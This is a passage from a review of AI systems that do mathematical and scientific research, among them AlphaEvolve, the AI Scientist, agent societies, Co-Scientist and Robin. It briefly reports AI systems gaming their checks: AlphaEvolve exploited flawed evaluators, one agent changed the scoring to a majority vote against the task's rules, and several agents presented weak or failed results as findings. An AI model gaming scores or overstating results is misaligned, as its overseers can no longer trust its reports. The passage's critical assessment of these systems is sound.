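Others have tried to beat some of these results. Damek Davis applied several optimization methods to the autocorrelation constant in the table and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's bound. AlphaEvolve also raised the lower bound on a related constant from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with methods that follow the slope of the score. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. The longer run arrived at similar methods, combined them with others and reached 0.961.

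Independent teams have also rebuilt the method and got similar results with different code. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *GigaEvo* reports narrowly beating AlphaEvolve, 2.636 to 2.635, at packing circles to maximize the sum of their radii. However, Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's figure as 2.6358, which rounds to 2.636, so the two are tied at that precision.

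In a few cases AlphaEvolve found a general rule rather than a single object. One rule was for building Kakeya sets in finite grids. These sets contain a line in every direction, and the goal is to make them as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's construction works in three dimensions for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but it improved only the smaller terms of the known bound. Two other Google systems handled the proof: Deep Think proved a formula for the size of the set, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

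Mathematicians have also built on the results. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction that Deep Think struggled to analyze. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and used it to find a better one, which Tao described in a separate paper.

### Programs that Google uses

Several of AlphaEvolve's programs run in Google's own systems. One helps decide which machine in a data center should take a new job. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the spare processor time goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that scores each machine as

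score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms are smallest in total when c equals m, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on a simulator fed with past workloads. Google then tested it on newer workloads and adopted it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

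AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that handles one heavy operation on a chip. The new version was 23% faster on average than the one Google's experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Separately, AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in part of the code that runs trained models.

Google made all of these measurements itself, and outsiders can't repeat them in its data centers. But the company tested the scheduling rule and the first kernel on cases not used in the search, and it has a strong interest in not slowing down its own machines. The evidence that these programs are useful is at least as strong as it is for any of the mathematical results.

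### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. It archives every modified agent that still works, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become the next parent, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version without an archive, which always built on the newest agent, did much worse. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

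This is the clearest case of an open archive helping without any model judging what was interesting. The final scores are weaker evidence of how well the agents would perform elsewhere, because the benchmark used to select the parents was also used to measure the result.

### Proofs in autumn 2026

The most famous results are proofs of stated theorems. A proof checker scored them exactly, but it gives no partial credit, so a model can't use the score to tell whether it is getting closer to a proof.

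On September 8, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the search took 88 hours, that translating the proof into Lean took another 17, and that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, though most people who refer to it mean the harder version, which has no outside force. Three days after the announcement, the institute said the problem had apparently been settled.

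OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The share it solved is lower, because "progress" can mean much less than a solution.

According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts, roughly 325, have computer-checkable proof code. The other 400 or so need human readers. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error one day after the release, which is too soon for the count to indicate much about how many errors the rest contain.

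On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean. It followed Claude's partial result in August. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and by his account Claude moved well ahead of him near the end.

Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who had no part in the work, ran his own computer checks and confirmed both this proof and a proof of the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25 and is less than 1/200 the length of the first. The hypothesis is short to state and dates from 1859, so there is little doubt about what the checkers confirmed.

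### Claude's protein binders

Protein design provides one large test outside mathematics and computing, with results that can be counted. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models designed binders for targets that people had picked. A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, and many drugs begin to work by sticking to a target in this way. Anthropic supplied a long prompt, access to papers, and publicly available programs for designing proteins and predicting their shapes. Claude then worked for one or two days at a time without scientific advice. It chose where on each target the binder should attach, generated candidates, improved them and selected 30 designs per target.

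Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Adaptyv says it received them anonymously, without knowing which model had made each one, and measured each twice at five concentrations. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their target. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. The researchers left out a sixteenth because the protein clumped and spoiled the measurements.

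Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound more often when each target had its own sessions (35.1%) than when one long session covered all the targets (26.7%). In the single long session, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs bound. Results also varied by target. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked, and only three did for BBF-14, an artificial protein. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, an important drug target, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

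Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for projects of this kind, but that figure comes from a database with a different mix of targets. Adaptyv's past design competitions allow a fairer comparison. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound when it worked on that target alone, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. Claude's strongest RBX1 binder had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar, against 25.7 for the competition's winner (lower means tighter binding). Claude beat the winners of five of six competitions and lost the one on Nipah virus.

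Claude also had thousands of hours on fast chips, and nobody gave human experts the same budget and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from Claude's decisions. The search had a stated objective but no exact scorer to guide it. Claude relied on programs that predict binding, and the laboratory tested the binders only at the end. As Adaptyv points out, the binders have passed only the first step toward a drug. They would still need to work in cells and be safe in patients.

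### Who chose the problems, and what the scores measured

People chose nearly every goal in this record. Most of AlphaEvolve's first mathematical discoveries were on problems suggested by Gómez-Serrano and Tao, who also advised on how to express them in code. A few hours of preparation was usually enough for each problem in the collection of 67, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

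AlphaEvolve also did better when researchers gave it hints. For one kind of Nikodym set in a plane of q² points, it at first found only sets that left out roughly q log q points. When the researchers mentioned that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how, it quickly found constructions that left out about that many. It beat the record for difference bases only after they gave it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

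A consistent scorer can still measure the wrong thing. In an early attempt at one inequality, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions for which the estimate failed and the score was impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues saw several such loopholes and came to regard evaluator design as a critical part of the work. They could spot the false records because they knew roughly what a plausible answer looked like.

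Search with a correct score can also produce results that few people need. AlphaEvolve improved Erdős's minimum overlap constant by less than one part in 100,000. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, a valid change that the company's later design tools would have made anyway. Georgiev and colleagues judged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was best at results that could already be reached by combining standard ideas, but where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination.

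More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, raised a related objection in September 2026, signing a declaration that the companies' push to use open problems as benchmarks harms mathematics and mathematicians. Gusev and Bernal Neira also worry that rushed announcements can come before results are understood and properly credited, but they don't think aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can now do this, whether or not mathematicians approve.

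## Model-judged systems in machine learning and simulation

Machine learning is a natural place to test judgment-driven search because outsiders can check much of what a system reports by running code. For example, they can rerun a training program to see whether it reaches the stated accuracy. A rerun can't show whether the experiment was worth doing, so developers have often turned to peer reviewers for confirmation. Since 2025, a few papers written entirely or mostly by machines have passed peer review. There is much less evidence that other researchers use the results.

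### How the AI Scientist works

The best-known of these systems is the AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system produces finished papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions. The first starts from a short human-written program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare.

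1. Ideas. A language model proposes variations on the ideas already in an archive. It gives each one a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
2. Novelty check. The model searches a database of papers in up to ten rounds, and the system discards ideas that closely resemble published work. Such a check can miss earlier work.
3. Experiments. The system takes a promising idea from the archive, plans up to five experiments and edits the starting program to run them. If the code crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.
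4. Write-up. The model fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
5. Review. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, collects five reviews from a language model and combines them into a decision. It follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The archive of ideas resembles the archive of tasks in *OMNI-EPIC*. In the first step, the model that proposed an idea also rates it, and no program can check the scores.

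Version 2 needs no starting program. The model consults the literature while drafting a proposal that reads like a paper's abstract, then writes its own code. The experiments form a tree in which each node is one program with its results. The system repeatedly picks several nodes and gives each a child, which either fixes a bug in the parent or tries to improve on it. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter.

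GPT-4o chooses which working node in this tree to extend, based on the node's measured performance, how its training went and the quality of its plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising node as the root of the next. A vision-language model inspects the plots, and a node with a misleading or unlabelled plot counts as broken.

Unlike AlphaEvolve's evaluator, this judge can rank a program above one with better numbers. Version 2's search is therefore guided by judgment, although a person still chooses the subfield.

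### Three papers at a workshop

Sakana AI and its partners submitted three papers written by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference. They had the organizers' consent and submitted the papers nowhere else. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, was about the limitations of deep learning, and the researchers prompted the system with that theme. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were machine-written, but not which ones.

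One of the three machine-written submissions received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 placed it in the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not meet that threshold. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the researchers withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw every machine-written submission.

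The workshop accepted 70% of its papers, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

Nobody edited the ideas, code or text of these papers, but people filtered the system's output at each stage. They picked the final three for their fit with the theme, for code that ran and did what the paper described, and for correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the system would still have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That reasonably answers the question of who wrote the papers, but the success rate of one in three applies only to the papers people selected, not to everything the system would have produced.

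The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop but gave other researchers no improved method to adopt. Lu and colleagues don't report anyone else using anything the system found.

### What the Nature version added, and what outsiders found

In a March 2026 *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer against real ICLR decisions, including decisions from 2025 that the underlying model can't have seen in training. For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees.

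| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The program matches a human committee on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. But the program errs by accepting about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the committee erred by rejecting many papers that the other committee accepted. The comparison is also rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences.

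A lenient reviewer is a poor filter when most papers are weak. If 10 papers in a batch of 100 deserved acceptance, then at the 2025 error rates the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90.

Lu and colleagues also report that papers from the AI Scientist score higher when it uses newer models or runs more experiments. These scores all come from the Automated Reviewer, so they reflect one model's judgment of another model's work.

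Outside evaluators have been less positive. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) cites an early independent evaluation of the AI Scientist that found weak literature reviews and frequent failed experiments. It also cites work by Luo and colleagues on machine-written research, which found that leaked data, misused metrics and results picked after the fact are much easier to detect in the code and logs than in the finished paper, which is what conference reviewers usually judge. Lu and colleagues themselves list underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

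### Main conferences, with more help from people

At least two papers produced largely by machines have passed review at a main conference. The first came from Zochi, a system built by the company Intology. In 2025, Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted the paper for its main proceedings. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

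ACL's main proceedings are more selective than a workshop, but Kirgis and colleagues warn against reading much into acceptances of this kind. A developer can generate many papers at little cost, submit them, and announce only the successes. Chance also plays a large part. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated its review. Acceptance also doesn't show whether a model's taste led Zochi to a good idea, or whether anyone has used the method since.

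The second paper came from Sakana AI's successor to the AI Scientist. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes using a development version of this successor to study Error Diffusion, an older alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The system extended Error Diffusion from two categories to many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on a standard set of small photographs. ALIFE 2026, the main artificial-life conference, accepted the system's paper for a talk. The three reviewers recommended strong accept, weak reject and weak accept.

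People steered this project throughout. They chose the topic, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid solution, and they prepared the move to a new kind of task, training agents by reward. Before submission they checked the code and every reference, removed citations that didn't support the text, and changed the claim that the method significantly beat the standard one to say that the two were on par. They added 664 words to the machine-written draft, about 17.5% of its length, and deleted 405. Lange and colleagues describe the result as the work of human researchers using a tool.

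The new system, the successor to the best-known judgment-driven research system, also selects candidates differently, largely by score. Each project now has an evaluation program that gives each candidate a single score, and a candidate replaces the current best only if it is correct and scores higher. A model still proposes ideas and checks candidates against a list of requirements. Lange and colleagues say that the earlier versions assessed implementations loosely, which could lead to weak validation and overfitting.

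In one project, this scored version extended a standard method called CMA-ES to design a new optimizer, a program that searches for good settings by trial and error. The new optimizer matched or beat CMA-ES on five of seven simulated control tasks that were not used in the search. Lange and colleagues released it in evosax, Lange's own software library, so others can install it, but they report no outside use so far.

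In another project, the system raised a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mostly by combining published techniques. In two of its three runs, one of the agents tested on that task changed the scoring to take a majority vote over several answers, although the original test allowed only one. The researchers found this by reading the code afterwards, after both the evaluation program and the list of requirements had failed to catch it.

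Google's ScientistTwo also works on problems with a stated target. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 107 problems from recent publications and report that it beat the best human result on 86, with an average improvement of 25.2% across all 107. They reran the code to confirm the reported numbers and found no invented references among the 1,814 cited. The gains are substantial, but they are results of objective-driven search, because people chose the problems and a measurable result defined success.

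### When the graders know the question well

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who had spent months on the same question as the agent, because a conference reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper. They found researchers who had written two unpublished papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026. Kirgis's team gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's models and additional computing power. The researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

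The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then tested those directions on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts over dozens of rounds. None of these reviews accepted a draft, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The models could therefore recognize weak research at least some of the time, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the direction of the work.

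The test covered two papers, and the graders knew the text was machine-written. They may also have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

### A Society of AI Scientists

The largest experiment of this kind is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors from November 2026. Maier (2026) summarizes its design and results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check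 the results by running code.

The agents were good at that kind of checking. Their audits recomputed headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. The agents also reported failure, and only 22.6% of the studies found support for their main hypothesis. They were weaker at interpreting results, and in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

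Judging a paper from its text alone worked less well than running its code. The agents founded a journal, and in one test its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. In another test, an agent turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and by 24 of the 120 they had called minor, so the referees could tell serious problems from small ones to some extent.

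The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the texts on a 10-point scale without seeing who had written them. The agents' studies scored about 2 points higher on experimental rigor and on matching claims to evidence, and 1.27 points higher on detail for reproducing the work. Human preprints scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 points higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints overall.

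This comparison is weak external confirmation because models did the rating. A second comparison counted what each paper contributed, in papers on continual learning, the agents' largest topic. Continual learning means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026.

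| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. A fairer test would use all submitted human papers, including rejected ones. The direction of the difference is still consistent with the ratings of unselected preprints. Maier adds that in most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

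Chains of citations among the agents' papers were no deeper than a random baseline would predict, although open-ended search is supposed to build on what it keeps. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring.

About 14 fixes (11% of 125) beat the strongest baseline, and other researchers could test each one by running code. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, the preprint is dated November 19, so it is too early to expect anyone outside the team to be using the fixes.

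### Agents that form their own research questions

Most research systems get more direction than a general topic. Gusev and Bernal Neira compared their own swarms with the most relevant earlier systems and found that people had given each earlier system at least one important element, such as the problem, the dataset, a score to improve or scientific corrections along the way.

Fujimura's October 2026 study let the agent choose the specific question and reported every run in its final series. The instructions set only a broad area, applying new technology to a problem in society. The agent wrote at least twelve questions and was instructed to revise or drop any that failed certain checks, such as whether existing work already covered the question. It then rated the questions for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total. All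 of these ratings were the agent's own opinion, so this was a clear case of selection by a model judge.

Five runs produced 77 candidate questions and five finished papers, with no scientific advice from people. A reviewer from a different model family reran each first draft and reproduced its numbers, but the conclusions needed more work. For one paper, the agent tested whether data derived from satellite images could help match wetlands with similar water conditions. The data seemed to help, but shuffled data produced changes just as large in the agent's own control tests. The agent presented the improvement anyway in the first draft. After the reviewer objected, it corrected the paper to say that the study did not establish any benefit.

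Two more models then reviewed the final papers on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 and Muse Wonder 4.1, which put the papers at or near workshop level. Both models rated correctness fairly high and novelty lower, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the study's main answer to be partly predictable from its design. According to Fujimura, the system is still weakest at choosing questions whose answers matter and aren't fixed by the design.

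The agent's choices were also narrow. Four of the five papers used the same new kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. The person who writes the instructions still has a great deal of influence over what the agent studies. After Fujimura replaced a restriction to computer science with a sentence suggesting problems in society, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about society.

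The model reviews should be treated with some caution. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December study by Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions, in which eight AI reviewers together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. Fujimura reports no human review of the five papers and no outside use of their results.

A larger test, the benchmark Into the Unknown, also let agents choose a direction, but within limits. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of fifteen recent scientific papers, for 135 submissions in all. A model graded the submissions in three stages: the integrity of the research, the completeness of the submission, and whether the work met the standards of the field. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 submissions passed the first stage and none passed all three. Missing a single criterion at any stage was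 enough to fail, so some of the papers may still have contained something of value.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes AI agents' work on four research ideas in machine learning. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems. The recurring problems listed in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* include poor scientific taste and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failures.

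### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports a result that would be valuable if it held up. It comes from Research City, a judgment-driven system in which about ten thousand agents compete for computing time. A person calls for proposals, and the agents that lead research groups decide whether to apply. Three model judges score every proposal, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and one on whether it is bold and worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive the computing time. The agents filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them became projects.

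The person in charge asked only for better ways to do pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. The agents chose growth, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. An early project found a small gain but left open whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another group of agents then proposed rebuilding the whole experiment with that computing included. In its tests, the grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, than a model trained from scratch. It reached the same quality with about 30% less computing.

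The group trained three models of each kind, and the difference between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the models trained from scratch. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the repeated runs don't rule out an error in the setup, which would affect all of them. Other groups in the city tested whether growing a model still beats training from scratch when the small model's training is counted, and they got conflicting results. Asaria and colleagues say that no outsider has yet reviewed the papers, so the 30% saving is unconfirmed.

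The model judges were also only partly responsible for the saving. They funded the proposals, but the person in charge wrote each new call in response to the earlier papers, which narrowed the research step by step. An outside laboratory could test the saving by training both kinds of model on the same data with the same total budget. Computing is expensive enough that laboratories would have good reason to adopt the method if they could reproduce a saving of that size.

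### Simulations that look alive

Research on artificial life often produces simulations that people find striking. Researchers write simple rules for many simulated cells or particles, run them, and look for patterns that move, grow or reproduce like living things. Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL) automates this last step with a vision-language model. The model turns images of each simulation into embeddings, and a program searches for rules whose images match a written description, keep changing in new ways as the simulation runs, or differ widely from those of other rules.

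ASAL is a borderline case of judgment-driven search because it uses the model's embeddings rather than its verdict on whether a simulation is interesting. When ASAL looks for images that keep changing, it does something close to novelty search, but it measures distances between embeddings instead of between positions in a maze. The model influences the search by determining which differences count as large. Two simulations can have similar embeddings even if a biologist would notice an important difference between them.

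Rerunning a simulation's rules can confirm that it behaves as its discoverers describe, but not that it is interesting. To test that, people could rate ASAL's selections alongside simulations drawn at random from the same set of rules, without knowing which are which. Their ratings would show whether the model's judgments match human taste, but not whether a pattern is lifelike beyond its appearance, because something can look like a cell without doing anything a cell does.

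For a stronger test, researchers could choose a property in advance, such as whether a pattern repairs itself after damage, and measure it in simulations that the search selected without using that property. They could also check whether a pattern is in existing collections. The best evidence of value would be other artificial-life researchers using the rules in their own experiments.

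## Model-chosen hypotheses tested by scientists

Laboratory experiments are a hard test of a model's judgment because their results don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis sounds. In two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, a model judge ranked hypotheses and people then tested some of them in the lab, where several of the tests succeeded. Experts have also checked the findings of a third system, Kosmos, largely by analyzing the same data themselves. In every case, people chose the disease or the question.

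### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research goal from a scientist and uses a supervisor program to split the work among several agents, each of them Google's Gemini model with its own instructions. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty, and a third groups similar ones so that the search covers more ground.

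A ranking agent then runs a tournament. It takes two hypotheses, stages a debate about their merits and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. In the standard formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. After the debate, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how fast ratings move. Take K = 32, a common value in chess, and suppose that a hypothesis rated 1,200 meets one rated 1,400. Its expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 24 points and its rival loses 24. If the favorite wins, only about 8 points change hands.

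Another agent refines and combines the top-rated hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. A last agent draws lessons from the debates to improve later rounds and writes the research proposal the scientist receives.

Google DeepMind compares the tournament to the methods behind its game-playing programs, AlphaGo and AlphaStar. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but Gemini judges which hypothesis wins a debate, so a high rating means that Gemini repeatedly chose the hypothesis over others. To try to tie these judgments to evidence, the system uses most of its computing time to check claims against papers and databases of proteins and chemicals. These checks can expose a false premise, but they can't show whether an untested drug will work.

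### Leukemia cells and liver tissue

Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In the work described in their 2025 preprint, specialists picked five drugs from its suggestions, and three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers report effects at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. By the time *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Co-Scientist had also proposed drug combinations. A Nature Asia press release, *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), describes the suggested treatments as potentially beneficial in cell lines and notes that they would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

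Many drugs slow the growth of leukemia cells in a dish, so three out of five may be a less impressive rate than it looks. The same specialists might have done as well choosing five drugs without the model. They also made the final selection, so they deserve some of the credit.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) included a small comparison of drug targets suggested by a model with targets picked by a researcher. Liver fibrosis is the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The team asked Co-Scientist how the disease is influenced by epigenomic changes, chemical changes that affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three targets: a group of enzymes called HDACs, the enzyme DNMT1, and the protein BRD4. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, read the literature and picked two more,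 EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The laboratory tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The researchers added a protein that triggers scarring, together with a drug, and tracked the scarring with a fluorescent label in the cells that produce collagen. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented scarring at a dose that did not poison the cells. So did all three BRD4 drugs they tried. The DNMT1 drug did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither drug against Peltz's targets reduced scarring.

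Two of the model's three targets worked, while neither of the scientist's two did. The difference could easily be luck. If two of the five targets work and the model gets three of the five at random, it will get both working targets 3 times in 10. Peltz's choices also had some support, since EZH2 drugs had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. They may have failed here because organoids differ from mice.

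BRD4 was already a known target for liver fibrosis, although Nature Asia credits Co-Scientist with discovering new ones. In 2015, another laboratory reported that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in this study, reduced the disease in mice. The experiments added the finding that vorinostat cut by 91% the changes that the scarring signal caused in chromatin, the material that packages DNA, and helped functional liver cells regrow. Several of the paper's authors work at Google, so replication by an unconnected laboratory would strengthen the result.

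The team told PsyPost that the paper's data came from a single prompt and Co-Scientist's response to it. If so, the researchers did not ask many times and keep the most promising answer. This does not show how many ideas the tournament eliminated before the response, or whether any of them would have worked.

### A question that researchers had already answered

Co-Scientist's third test concerned bacterial genetics. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which spread to new cells by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family of islands produces its own capsid, the protein shell that holds the DNA, but has no tail, the part that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why the same islands are found in many bacterial species, even though a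 phage usually infects only a few.

The researchers had found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it. The islands' capsids can join to the tails of different phages, and the tail determines which species the particle can enter. When the researchers asked Co-Scientist the same question, it gave five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their finding.

Much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the group published evidence that these islands take their tails from phages, and they gave Co-Scientist that paper along with the question. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. Penadés has said that the pieces were all published, but in different places, and that the system put them together.

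This case tests the ranking more directly than the drug experiments do, because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. A random ordering of five hypotheses would put the right one first 20% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that the judge can tell a good hypothesis from a bad one. Twenty such questions would be much more informative if the researchers fixed the list in advance and reported every answer.

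### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Robin uses a model judge for more of its decisions. A user names a disease, and Robin's literature agents read about it. A language model then proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test that could show whether a drug affects that mechanism. The judge ranks the ten proposals, and Robin uses the top one as its experimental strategy. Robin then proposes 30 drugs for that test, and the judge ranks those too. People run the experiments, an agent called Finch analyzes the data, and Robin uses the results to propose more drugs.

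Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied their system, Robin, to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin chose to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. Through phagocytosis, these cells swallow and digest worn-out parts of the neighboring light-sensing cells. They do this less well in people with the disease.

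OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge. The judge compared reports on two drugs at a time for their scientific rationale, pharmacology and supporting studies. The program randomly picked 300 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 drugs. It then estimated a strength s for each drug, using a statistical model in which drug i beats drug j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and ranked the drugs by strength.

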